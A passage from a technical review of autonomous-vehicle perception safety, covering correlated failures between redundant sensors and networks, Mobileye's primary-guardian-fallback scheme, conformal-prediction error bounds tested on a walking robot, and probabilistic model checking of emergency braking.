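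Gottschalk and colleagues find the same pattern when they estimate how many labelled images are needed to test a system that fails only when all its networks fail. In their most favourable scenario, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion images, compared with 52 million if the system has two independent networks and 1.5 million if it has three. If two networks have a correlation of 0.01, the requirement rises to 37 billion. They remark that correlations this low are rare in nature and calculate what it would take to prove one. Two subsystems need a correlation of around $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$ or less, where $p_{\text{tol}}$ is the system's permitted failure probability. Showing this takes about $z^2/p_{\text{tol}}$ samples, where $z^2$ is roughly 3 to 14 depending on the confidence level, which is about as many as the direct test needs.

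They also measured correlations between the errors of neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks. When two networks learned from the same images of handwritten letters, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Giving them separate training images reduced this to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. On small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.73 with the same training images and 0.65 with separate ones. Gottschalk and colleagues then added a training penalty for making the same mistakes. A very strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

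In the experiment closest to using several sensors, five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, much lower than for networks that saw the same image. At least three of the five networks were right 82% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors had been independent.

These networks got roughly a tenth to a third of the images wrong, so their correlations may not carry over to failures that occur once in 100,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues also caution that the findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. But the experiments undermine the idea that developing networks separately is enough to make their failures independent.

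### Why different sensors might fail separately

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend approximate independence on physical grounds. Radar works well in bad weather but can produce errors around irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the errors to differ: the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because particles in the air reflect its light. The argument counts misses and ghosts separately, so a camera miss and a lidar ghost are not a joint error. They add that a lidar reporting many dangers in fog would make the car drive slowly, so even an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

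Sensor diversity helps to the extent that different conditions are difficult for different sensors. Suppose that two subsystems fail independently under any given conditions, but that each faces difficult conditions during one thousandth of driving time, and these raise its miss probability a thousandfold. If the same conditions are difficult for both, the subsystems miss dangers together about 250 times as often as their average rates would suggest, so $c$ is about 250. If conditions are never difficult for both at once, $c$ is about 0.75, so joint misses are rarer than they would be if the subsystems failed independently overall.

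The causes of missed detections probably differ a good deal between a camera and a radar, but some overlap is hard to avoid. Fog scatters some lidar light back to the car before it reaches the vehicle ahead, so lidar can miss objects in fog too. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is hidden from all three sensors. The defence by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is qualitative and includes no measured value of $c$.

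Werling and colleagues propose investigating dependence between sensor channels without waiting for joint failures. Engineers list the conditions that might affect each channel, measure on a test track how its detection distance changes with them, and combine the results in a simulation of all three channels. In their example, the same three conditions affect every channel: how far another vehicle is offset from the one in front of it, that vehicle's angle, and the speed of the car carrying the sensors. They advise including even a weak influence if it acts on several channels. They also model rain and road friction together, because rain shortens detection distances and cars take longer to stop on a wet road.

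The result is only as good as the list of shared conditions and the experiments that test them. Werling and colleagues show this with artificial data for which they know the right answer. When they changed one condition at a time, 100 experiments failed to reveal that the other vehicle's angle mattered, because they varied the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. When they tested the conditions in combination, 96 experiments were enough to reveal the effect. Neither design can reveal a shared condition that is missing from the list.

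Dividing the risk by scenario also makes the targets easier to reach. In another example with illustrative figures, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once in 50 hours, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. If this scenario may cause at most $10^{-9}$ such injuries per hour, the system may fail in at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$ of the encounters. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take six million encounters without a failure. With a two-out-of-three vote and independent failures, each channel would need only about 7,300, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise this to around 180,000. Werling and colleagues specify independent training data for the camera, lidar and radar channels of their example system. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with letters and photographs, separate training data reduced the correlation, but it stayed well above 0.01.

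### Many detections in one rule

Redundancy can also come from a single perception system, because a decision usually depends on many detections. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein study a car that divides its surroundings into a grid and classifies what occupies each cell. The car's rule for swerving into the oncoming lane requires that an obstacle is blocking its own lane and that the relevant part of the oncoming lane is free of pedestrians, cars and motorcycles. Their central observation is that two rules that are equivalent when every detection is correct can have very different error rates when some detections are wrong.

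Fränzle and Hein's example is a flat obstacle that always covers exactly six of the 15 cells ahead. With perfect detection, it makes no difference whether the rule requires one cell or six to report an obstacle. They assume that each covered cell reports the obstacle with probability 0.85, each empty cell falsely reports one with probability 0.2, and all these errors are independent.

| Cells that must report an obstacle | Ghost when the lane is clear | Miss when an obstacle is there |
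|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.166 |

Requiring six reports instead of one cuts the rate of ghosts by a factor of 16, to less than a third of the rate in a single cell. However, the rule then misses a real obstacle about 17% of the time, roughly as often as a single cell does. Fränzle and Hein describe this as trading availability for safety, since the car makes fewer unjustified swerves but also fails to make some that it should.

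That description fits a manoeuvre that the car can safely omit. If the same rule triggered emergency braking, misses would be the greater danger, and requiring six reports would raise the probability of a miss from two in a million to one in six. Misses are also the greater danger when the car checks the oncoming lane, because missing a motorcycle there could permit a fatal swerve. A designer would want very few reports to be enough to block the swerve, even though ghosts would then often block it unnecessarily.

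Fränzle and Hein also outline a method for choosing the rule automatically. The designer sets the highest acceptable probability of an unjustified manoeuvre. Among rules that would behave identically under perfect perception, an optimisation program then searches for the one that permits justified manoeuvres most often within that limit. These rules can differ because some combinations of reports cannot be true. For example, if every real obstacle covers at least two cells, a report of exactly one occupied cell must contain an error, so a rule can either permit or forbid the manoeuvre in that case. If the limit is strict, there may be no suitable rule. The basic method lists every combination, so it becomes impractical with considerably more than 20 detections, although grouping similar combinations would reduce the work. The paper reports no experiments with the method.

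The independence assumption is as important here as in a vote between sensors. Fränzle and Hein expect the gains to grow exponentially as the grid becomes finer. In the example, dividing each cell into four gives 60 cells, of which the obstacle covers 24. If the errors in all 60 were independent, requiring 20 reports would reduce ghosts to about 1.1% and misses to about 0.3%. But the four small cells within each original cell show the same patch of road through the same lens. If their reports always agreed, requiring 20 small cells would be the same as requiring five of the original ones, with ghosts at 16% and misses at 5%. Real error rates would fall in between. Fränzle and Hein expect errors in neighbouring cells to be related, and leave the analysis to future work.

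### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but not for the shape of the lane ahead, because three systems can give three different answers. Mobileye therefore uses an arrangement it calls primary, guardian and fallback. The primary system produces an answer, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the car uses the fallback system's answer if the guardian rejects the primary's. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote, because the car uses the fallback's answer whenever the other two disagree.

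Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each system fails independently with probability at most $\epsilon$, the error of the combination is of order $\epsilon^2$. The result follows from three cases in which the car ends up with a wrong answer:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is also wrong.
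- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires at least two failures, so the total is at most $3\epsilon^2$, the same as for misses in a majority vote with $c = 1$. The arrangement therefore extends the vote to more kinds of decision, but it still needs failures to be independent. This could be especially difficult to achieve for the guardian. If worn lane markings cause the primary to choose the wrong lane, a guardian that relies on the same markings is likely to accept it.

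The same presentation argues for keeping the sensors in separate channels instead of feeding them all into one large network. It describes an artificial problem in which two sensors are easy to learn from and a third is hard. Separately trained systems combined by majority vote reach an error of order $\epsilon^2$, while a single network trained on all three sensors stays at $\epsilon$ for a long time because it relies on the easy ones. This suggests that separate channels can make better use of diverse sensors, but the artificial problem assumes that sensors fail independently, so the result is not evidence that real sensors do.

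Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also describe automatic labelling of training data and a large "teacher" network that smaller networks learn to imitate. These methods save work, but if the channels in one car learned from the same teacher or the same labels, a systematic mistake in either could reappear in every channel, however different their sensors are.

### Separate targets and the published evidence

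Mobileye aims for the longest possible mean time between failures in perception and for "zero events" in driving policy, its name for planning. The company says RSS achieves zero events by guaranteeing that the car never causes an accident. Like the RSS theorem, this guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, so zero is not a measured accident rate.

The company defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This definition is much narrower than the one in the $6cp^2$ argument, which includes safety-critical misses and ghosts, many of which do not lead to a crash. The same perception system will therefore have a lower failure rate under the company's definition.

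The overall target also varies between the company's documents. The RSS paper set a target of a thousandfold improvement on human drivers. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a mean time between failures at least as long as that of human drivers. It also requires the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable, because a car could match human drivers on average and still take risks that a careful driver would not.

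Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. It says that validating each channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges sensor data before building a model of the scene. The vehicles are evidence that each channel can handle all of perception on its own, which a vote or a backup requires. However, the saving in data comes from multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities, and the company does not report how often both fail on the same scene.

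Such a count would be useful long before it could confirm the final target. Suppose that each channel fails once in $10^4$ hours, as in Weast's example, and that engineers run both on the same million hours of recordings. Each would fail about 100 times. If no two failures coincided, the 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate would be $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, so $c$ would be at most 300 and the correlation at most about 0.03. This would rule out strong dependence, but it would only support a claim of at most one joint failure in about 330,000 hours, instead of one in $10^8$.

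## Error bounds measured on data and tried on robots

All the bounds so far depend on figures for how large perception errors are and how often a detector misses something. Engineers obtain these figures by recording the same scenes with the perception system and a more accurate reference system, then comparing their outputs. The figures are only as accurate as the reference and apply only to scenes like those recorded.

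### The reference and its own errors

A reference can come from instruments, people or both. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used differential GPS to locate a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track in Virginia. Trained researchers then marked both targets by hand in 1,231 camera images. For the public driving data sets KITTI and nuScenes, annotators also marked the objects in recordings of real traffic.

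Small errors in the reference barely change the measured error. If a detector's distance errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and the reference has independent errors of 0.3 m, the measured standard deviation is 1.04 m. Objects missing from the reference are a bigger problem. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a lidar-based car detector on KITTI. In one setting, the detector accepted 1,536 detections that counted as wrong and lay where the annotators had marked almost nothing. Some of these may have been real cars that the annotators left out, but nobody has checked how many.

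An object that is missing from both the reference and the detector's output does not count as an error. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) lists rules of thumb that exclude objects from common tests. KITTI's evaluation ignores objects that look too small in the image, the Waymo data set limits the range within which annotators mark objects, and nuScenes includes an object only if it produced points in the sensor data. The nuScenes rule removes the objects that the sensors failed to pick up, so a miss rate measured on that data is likely to be too low. Hoss and colleagues use the term ontological uncertainty for aspects of a scene that are unknown even to the people who prepare the reference.

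### Errors that change a decision

A raw count of errors includes many that don't affect how the car drives. To find those that do, a tester can give a planner the system's list of objects, then the reference list, and compare the resulting actions. The results apply only to that planner, and the tester has to repeat the comparison after every update. Using the RSS rules in place of the planner avoids this, and leads to the definitions of misses and ghosts given earlier. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of nobody who had demonstrated the RSS version on real data. They also describe a cruder method that weights errors by position, so that an error straight ahead counts more than one far to the side. This method needs no planner, but somebody has to choose the weights.

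Mori and colleagues ask which objects a car needs to perceive. They call an object irrelevant if it can't restrict the car's safe actions even under worst-case assumptions about the road layout, the object's movements and the car's own reaction time. These assumptions classify some objects as relevant that turn out not to matter, which is safer than ignoring objects that do. Their method covers collisions on motorways and does not specify how accurately the car must perceive a relevant object.

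Testers can also check whether a detector's stated confidence is right. In an example from Hoss and colleagues, the detector is overconfident if a pedestrian is present in only 70% of the detections to which it assigns a probability between 80% and 90%. This check matters for methods that turn the detector's own estimate of its error into a safety margin.

### Distance, weather and blocked views

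Jiang and colleagues measured how far away a detector remains reliable. They scored each image by multiplying the overlap between the detected and true boxes by the detector's confidence. The reliable range is the greatest distance at which this score has more than a chosen probability of exceeding a chosen threshold. The table shows this range for the red car, averaged over many probabilities and thresholds, for three of the five detectors they tested on this task.

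| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 57.2 m | 3.8 m |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 86.6 m | 29.6 m |
| GLIP | 60.2 m | 42.6 m | 37.3 m |

The detector with the longest range on a clear day has the shortest on a rainy night, so testing only in good weather would have favoured the wrong one for bad weather. On the rainy night, none of the five came close to the 79.1 m that RSS requires in the earlier example. These are general-purpose detectors with no extra training for the test track, and a carmaker's own software would probably do better. The averages are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't give the distance at which misses become as rare as one in 1,000.

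*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) also found that detection was harder at night than in fog or rain. In its example images, the detector found a nearby vehicle in the dark but missed pedestrians and buses around it.

In an experiment from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a parked vehicle that partly hid a stop sign delayed recognition of the sign, even with no cloud, rain or fog. Among the weather factors, fog density and the height of the sun had the greatest effect.

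Patel and Jung's figures are for wrong detections, not misses. They counted a detection as wrong if it did not overlap a marked car closely enough. On KITTI, 34% of detections closer than about 35 m were wrong, as were 76% of those farther away. On nuScenes, the share was 33% in clear weather and 42% in rain. These shares are high partly because they started from detections with very low confidence, intending to reject the doubtful ones later. Still, a single error figure for all distances and weather conditions would hide most of this variation.

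### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which the adaptive cruise control method applied to the braking of the car ahead, can also turn recorded perception errors into a bound. Suppose that an engineer wants to bound how far a car overestimates the gap ahead during a drive. The method has four steps:

1. Record $N$ drives with a reference system and note the largest overestimate in each.
2. Sort the $N$ values from smallest to largest.
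3. Choose a failure level $\delta$ and compute $k = (N+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up to a whole number.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest value as the bound. If $k$ is larger than $N$, the bound is infinite.

For example, suppose the largest overestimates from each of nine drives are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 m. For a failure level of 0.2, $k$ is 8 and the bound is 1.6 m. For 0.1, $k$ is 9 and the bound is 2.4 m. For 0.05, $k$ is 10, so nine drives are too few to give a finite bound.

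The method works because a tenth drive under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the eighth-smallest of the recorded values only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 0.2. In general, if $E_{\text{new}}$ is the error in a new case and $\hat{q}$ is the bound, then

$$P(E_{\text{new}} \le \hat{q}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

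The only assumption is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent drives from the same mix of conditions satisfy this, but successive images from one drive do not, so the example uses one value per drive.

The guarantee holds on average over new cases like the calibration cases, but not for each situation separately. If it rains on a tenth of drives, a bound with 95% coverage could hold on every dry drive and fail on half of the rainy ones. An engineer can calculate a separate bound for rain, but needs enough rainy drives to do so.

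As in the cruise control example, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 drives and a failure level of $10^{-3}$, the bound is the largest error recorded. About 37% of such calibration sets give a bound that fails more than once in 1,000 drives, and 5% give one that fails more than three times in 1,000. Having 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most $10^{-3}$ requires 2,995 drives, the same number that a test without failures would need to support that claim.

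### How many cases a finite bound needs

The bound is finite only if $k$ is no larger than $N$, so

$$(N+1)(1-\delta) \le N, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad N \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1.$$

A failure level of $10^{-3}$ therefore requires at least 999 cases. Cheng and colleagues considered a level of $10^{-8}$ necessary for predictions of other drivers, which requires at least 99,999,999 cases, or about 11,400 years of driving if each case is an hour's drive. Conformal prediction avoids the risk of a badly fitting curve, but it can't extrapolate as a fitted curve can.

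With the minimum number of cases, the largest recorded error alone determines the bound. A single mistake in the reference could then make the bound far too large, but an engineer who discards the largest error because it looks like a mistake loses the guarantee.

This scheme can cover missed objects if the engineer counts each miss as an infinite error. The bound is then infinite when the share of drives with a miss is clearly above $\delta$.

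### A walking robot in a room full of chairs

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) applied conformal prediction to a four-legged robot that has to cross a room without hitting chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs the robot's depth camera sees, and the robot plans a path around the boxes. The network was not trained for these rooms, so its boxes are often too small or in the wrong place. Dixit and colleagues used calibration to decide how much to enlarge them.

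The errors depend on where the robot stands, and enlarging the boxes changes where it goes. If the engineers collected errors along the robot's original paths, the calibration data would not represent the views along its new ones. The earlier lorry example involved the same effect.

Dixit and colleagues treated a whole room as one calibration case and scored it by its worst view. They simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs and ran the detector from a fixed set of 2,000 positions in each. A room's score is the smallest enlargement of the detector's boxes that makes them cover all visible chairs from every position. The robot's planner uses the same positions, so the score remains valid whichever path the robot takes.

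They then selected an enlargement that should keep the robot safe in at least 85% of new rooms. They made the quantile stricter so that the 85% figure holds with 99% confidence for their calibration set. This enlarged each box by 0.73 m on each side. A comparison method that averaged the errors over positions gave 0.02 m.

An extra 0.73 m around every chair could easily block the robot's way. To prevent this, the robot combines its views as it walks and treats a spot as free once any view shows it is free. This is sound because, if the bound holds in that room, the enlarged boxes cover the visible chairs in every view. Even so, passages 1.8 m wide left the robot only 0.4 m of usable space.

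In 100 new simulated rooms, the calibrated robot had no collisions. The robot using the comparison method collided in 14% of rooms and mistook part of a chair for free space in 54%. Dixit and colleagues then made the planner give more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. The share of rooms where the robot mistook part of a chair for free space rose to 64% with the comparison method, but only from zero to 2% with calibration. This is good evidence that the worst-view score works as intended.

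They also tested both methods on a real robot, once each in 30 arrangements of chairs. The calibrated robot was safe in 27 of 30 trials (90%), compared with the guaranteed 85%. With the comparison method, the robot collided in half of its trials and mistook part of a chair for free space in all of them.

The 30 physical trials are consistent with the promise but too few to establish it. With three failures in 30, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 24%. With no collisions in 100 simulated rooms, the limit is about 3% for rooms of that kind. Trials on this scale can therefore confirm a bound of a few per cent, or somewhat more, in the setting where they take place, but they can't reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 rooms.

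Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the physical trials either. It requires new rooms to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, but the real rooms had four to eight chairs and the simulated calibration rooms had one to five. Dixit and colleagues used digital models of real furniture to keep the difference small, and the result suggests they succeeded. People or furniture that moved would be a much larger change, and the method assumes that obstacles stand still.

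Dixit and colleagues also split the 400 rooms between retraining the detector and calibrating it. With 200 rooms for each, the enlargement fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%. The smaller calibration set required a more extreme quantile to give the same confidence, which outweighed any benefit from the extra training.

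### Bounds that depend on the state

One bound for every position is wasteful if perception is poor only in certain places. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each. For every recorded trajectory, they take the largest error within a region and apply conformal prediction to these values. If region $i$ has failure level $\delta_i$, the union bound gives

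$$P(\text{all errors stay within their regions' bounds}) \ge 1 - \sum_i \delta_i.$$

This probability applies to a whole trajectory, so the risk does not have to be summed over time steps. An optimisation program chooses the regions and can give each one a different share of the permitted failures. Geng and colleagues choose the regions using one set of trajectories and calculate the bounds using another, because the guarantee would not hold if the same data were used for both.

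A reachability analysis then uses these bounds to calculate every state the system could reach if perception errors stayed within them. If none of these states is dangerous, the system is safe with at least the stated probability. This is the worst-case repair from the section on deterministic envelopes, except that the error limits now come from data and have a known chance of being exceeded.

Geng and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with a target of 95%. They recorded 4,000 trajectories for each and kept half for testing. In the first simulation, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a neural network estimates its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the calculated sets of reachable states were 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied by time instead of by state. The errors stayed within their bounds in 95.2% of test trajectories.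 The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based method.

The second simulation was of a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner, where most of its perception errors occur. The gain was small, with the reachable area shrinking by about 0.5% and the guaranteed distance from the wall increasing from about 20 to 21 cm. The bounds held in 97.5% of test trajectories, more than the target, probably because the union bound is conservative.

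Simulating 2,000 test trajectories measures a 5% failure rate to within about one percentage point, which is much more precise than 30 trials with a robot. But the 5% applies to a single corner lasting five seconds, so it is a far weaker guarantee than the hourly targets for cars. Lower failure rates quickly require many more trajectories because the regions have to share the total. If 5% is split equally among nine regions, each region needs at least 179 trajectories that pass through it, and a total of $10^{-3}$ raises that minimum to 8,999.

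The guarantee also depends on the controller. The recorded trajectories came from the controller being analysed, and a different controller could take the car through different states and produce different errors. Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem by using the worst case over all positions, which requires a larger margin. The racing analysis also assumes that the tyres never slip, so its model differs from real driving in the same way as the RSS formula.

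### Hazards that the robot does not recognise

A robot can enlarge the box it draws around a hazard only if it has detected the hazard. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* deals with hazards that a robot may fail to recognise in an unfamiliar building or street. The robot in the paper uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in words, to identify places to avoid, such as the area around a wet-floor sign or behind a line of traffic cones.

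The analysis is based on a function $m$, the probability that one new observation reveals a hazard at a given position relative to the robot. If observations were independent, a hazard would remain undetected after $k$ of them with probability $(1-m)^k$. In a test on 100 images, the model predicted unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time. With $m = 0.85$, four independent observations would leave about one hazard in 2,000 undetected. But if 5% of hazards are undetectable to the model, at least 5% remain undetected however many observations the robot makes.

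The paper sets aside a third of the permitted risk for such cases and uses deliberately low values of $m$ for the rest. It guarantees that the robot will complete 90% of its journeys safely, provided the values of $m$ are low enough. The guarantee depends mostly on that condition, and 100 images are not much evidence for it.

In simulation, the planner steered the robot towards a hazard in 30 trials, and the robot avoided it in 28. A real robot in a laboratory did so in 13 of 15 such trials, or 87%. This is slightly below the guarantee, but a robot that was truly safe 90% of the time would do no better in almost half of such tests. The trials also covered few situations, because the researchers repeated six simulated tasks and three physical ones five times each. Recognising the same line of cones five times is weaker evidence than recognising five different hazards.

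### When the conditions change

Patel and Jung tested what happens to a statistical guarantee when a detector moves from one set of conditions to another. Their detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty, calculated from the outputs of four neural networks, exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold on data from one condition so that, on average, no more than a set share of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong. Like conformal prediction, the procedure assumes that new data resemble the old.

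A threshold set in clear weather to keep wrong detections within a 10% limit let through 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not fall (0.84 in clear weather, 0.86 in rain), so an engineer who monitored only this measure would have had no warning. The error rate rose because more of the detections in rain were wrong to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames.

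Transferred thresholds that met a strict limit of 1% in the new condition accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A limit this strict reduces false detections, but the planner would not receive detections for most of the cars that the detector had found.

These results treat every frame as independent, and Patel and Jung warn that this overstates the evidence. Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same place. When they counted each frame separately, 168 of their 240 comparisons were conclusive about whether the detector met the limit in the new condition. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, only five were conclusive, and in all five the detector met a 10% limit. The rainy recordings also differed from the others in location and traffic. The rise from 9% to 17% is therefore a reason to test in rain, but it does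 not prove that rain breaks the guarantee.

For a limit of 1%, Patel and Jung calculate that an engineer needs, in each condition, at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. To get the data for a separate test in each condition, engineers can record rare conditions more often than they occur in normal driving. The car must then either recognise the current condition or use one threshold that passes the test in every condition.

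Weighting the calibration cases can also restore the guarantee when only the mix of scenes changes. If rain is three times as common in the new area, rainy cases count for more in calculating the bound. The engineer has to know how the mix has changed, and errors within each kind of scene must be distributed as they were before. Weighting does not help if a condition such as snow is missing from the calibration data, because there are no cases to weight.

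## Simulation and model checking of perception, decision and braking together

A measured error rate shows how often a detector fails, but whether a failure leads to a collision depends on when it happens and what the car does next. Engineers therefore model perception, decision and braking in a closed loop, where perception drives action and action changes what the car perceives next. Many start with automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when it detects an obstacle ahead.

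A detector's per-frame miss rate does not by itself determine how often a car fails to brake, because misses in successive frames may be correlated. Suppose that the detector misses an obstacle in 10% of camera frames, and that the car must detect the obstacle in at least one of five frames to stop in time. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake with probability $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$. If a miss always persists through all five frames, perhaps because the obstacle is an overturned trailer that the detector does not recognise, the probability is 0.1.

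A two-state Markov chain covers the cases in between. The detector is either detecting or missing the obstacle, and has a fixed chance of switching at each frame. If a run of misses lasts $L$ frames on average, one miss follows another with probability $1 - 1/L$, and

$$P(\text{five misses}) = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)^4.$$

| Average run of misses | Probability of missing all five frames |
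|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent misses) | $10^{-5}$ |
| 1.5 frames | 0.0012 |
| 2 frames | 0.006 |
| 5 frames | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0.1 |

Lengthening the average run from 1.1 to 1.5 frames makes a failure more than 100 times as likely.

*The missing link* (2021) builds part of a safety case around this problem. In one of its examples, a car repeatedly mislocates an oncoming vehicle, misjudges its speed as a result, and turns left in front of it. The developer has to supply a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the dangerous sequence using the probabilities of single-frame errors. The expression can differ between conditions because they can change how the errors relate to each other. In the braking example, a suitable value might be $10^{-5}$ on a clear day and 0.1 in heavy rain.

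### Replacing the camera with an error model

Simulating realistic sensor data takes a lot of computing and is unnecessary for studying how perception errors affect driving. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sensors and perception software with a perception error model. This program takes the true list of objects from the simulator and returns a list that the car's perception system might have produced, with some objects missing, misplaced or misclassified. The planner then acts on the altered list.

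They connected such a model to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and simulated a car that catches up with another vehicle and follows it to a red light. They generated misses with a two-state Markov chain like the one above and varied the average time before a switch, up to ten seconds. This separates how often a detector misses an object from how long each loss lasts, a distinction that standard accuracy scores do not make. They ran each setting at least 30 times, which is enough to compare settings but far too few to estimate a small probability.

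An error model's accuracy is limited by the information it uses. *PEM* (2023), a follow-up paper, lists four influences on perception errors: where the object is relative to the car, the object's own properties, whether something hides it, and how the scene changes over time. For example, lidar works less well on dark surfaces, so a model that ignored colour would give a black car the average detection rate. The rates have to come from comparisons with a reference system, so they are subject to the limits of that data.

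### How model checking computes the collision probability

Simulation samples some of the things that could happen, whereas probabilistic model checking accounts for all of them. The engineer describes the car by a finite set of states, such as combinations of distance, speed and recent detections, and specifies the probability of each transition between states. A program then computes the probability of ever reaching a collision.

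*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A car approaches an obstacle at 11 m/s and makes one decision per second. If it detects the obstacle, it brakes and slows by 10 m/s. At a distance of $d$ metres, the detection probability is $1 - d/20$.

If the car starts 13 m away, it covers 11 m in the first second whatever it decides. With probability 0.35, it detects the obstacle at 13 m and has slowed to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away. It then has one more chance to stop, and succeeds with probability 0.9. If it misses the obstacle at 13 m, it is still at full speed when it is 2 m away and will crash. The probability of avoiding a collision is therefore 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315.

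If the car starts 14 m away, the first detection has a probability of only 0.3, but the car then has two chances to stop, at 3 m and at 2 m. The probability of avoiding a collision is 0.3 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.9) = 0.2955. Starting a metre farther away is slightly less safe, because the lower chance of an early detection outweighs the extra room.

This result contradicts an assumption that can make model checking faster. Real distances and speeds are continuous, so a model has to group them into intervals. From one interval the car may reach several others, depending on where in the interval it started, and the model checker has to consider them all to find the worst case. Cleaveland and colleagues reduce this work by assuming "monotonic safety", meaning that being farther away or slower never makes the car less safe. The model can then drop any transition that leads to a safer state than another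 available transition. They prove that this leaves the worst-case probability unchanged if the assumption holds. In their braking study, the full model took about ten times as long to check as the trimmed one and gave similar results.

Driving more slowly can also be less safe. In another of their examples, a car detects an obstacle half the time, and brakes at 3 m/s² when it is more than 11 m away and at 10 m/s² when it is closer. If the car starts 20 m away at 9 m/s, it is 11 m away after one second, which is within hard-braking range, and it avoids a collision with probability 0.5. At 8 m/s it is still 12 m away after one second, so a detection there triggers only gentle braking, and the probability of avoiding a collision falls to 0.34.

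These examples are artificial, with a whole second between decisions, but the assumption also failed in a small version of the more realistic model. The full model gave a worst-case collision probability of 1.4%, and the trimmed model gave 1.0%. The assumption held without exception in 15 of the 17 comparisons between states that the trimming relied on. The shortcut is therefore useful for comparing designs, but a safety claim that relies on it needs separate evidence that the assumption holds near the points where the braking rule or the detection rate changes.

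For the more realistic model, Cleaveland and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a YOLO neural-network detector. They collected 180,500 observations in 500 simulated drives. The detection probability in their model depends on the distance and on the results of the last three frames, so the model includes short runs of misses. In 300 simulated approaches from 160 m at 20 m/s, the car crashed 20 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 10% for the collision probability. The trimmed model gave higher collision probabilities than the simulations, so it was conservative in this test, although this was not guaranteed.

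### Interval models built from data

The detection probabilities in that model are estimates, but the calculation treats them as exact. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give the model checker a range for each probability instead, and it finds the lowest and highest collision probabilities that any values in those ranges allow. They construct the ranges in three steps:

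1. Divide the distances into bins and count the detections in each.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin. For an overall confidence of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ bins, each interval needs a confidence of $1-\alpha/n$.
3. Widen each interval by the estimated change in the detection probability from one end of the bin to the other.

The third step is necessary because the average detection probability for 30–35 m overstates the probability at 35 m. In a test with an artificial detector whose true detection probabilities were known, the range from the full method contained the true safety probability for every bin width tested. Without the widening, the range contained it only for very narrow bins.

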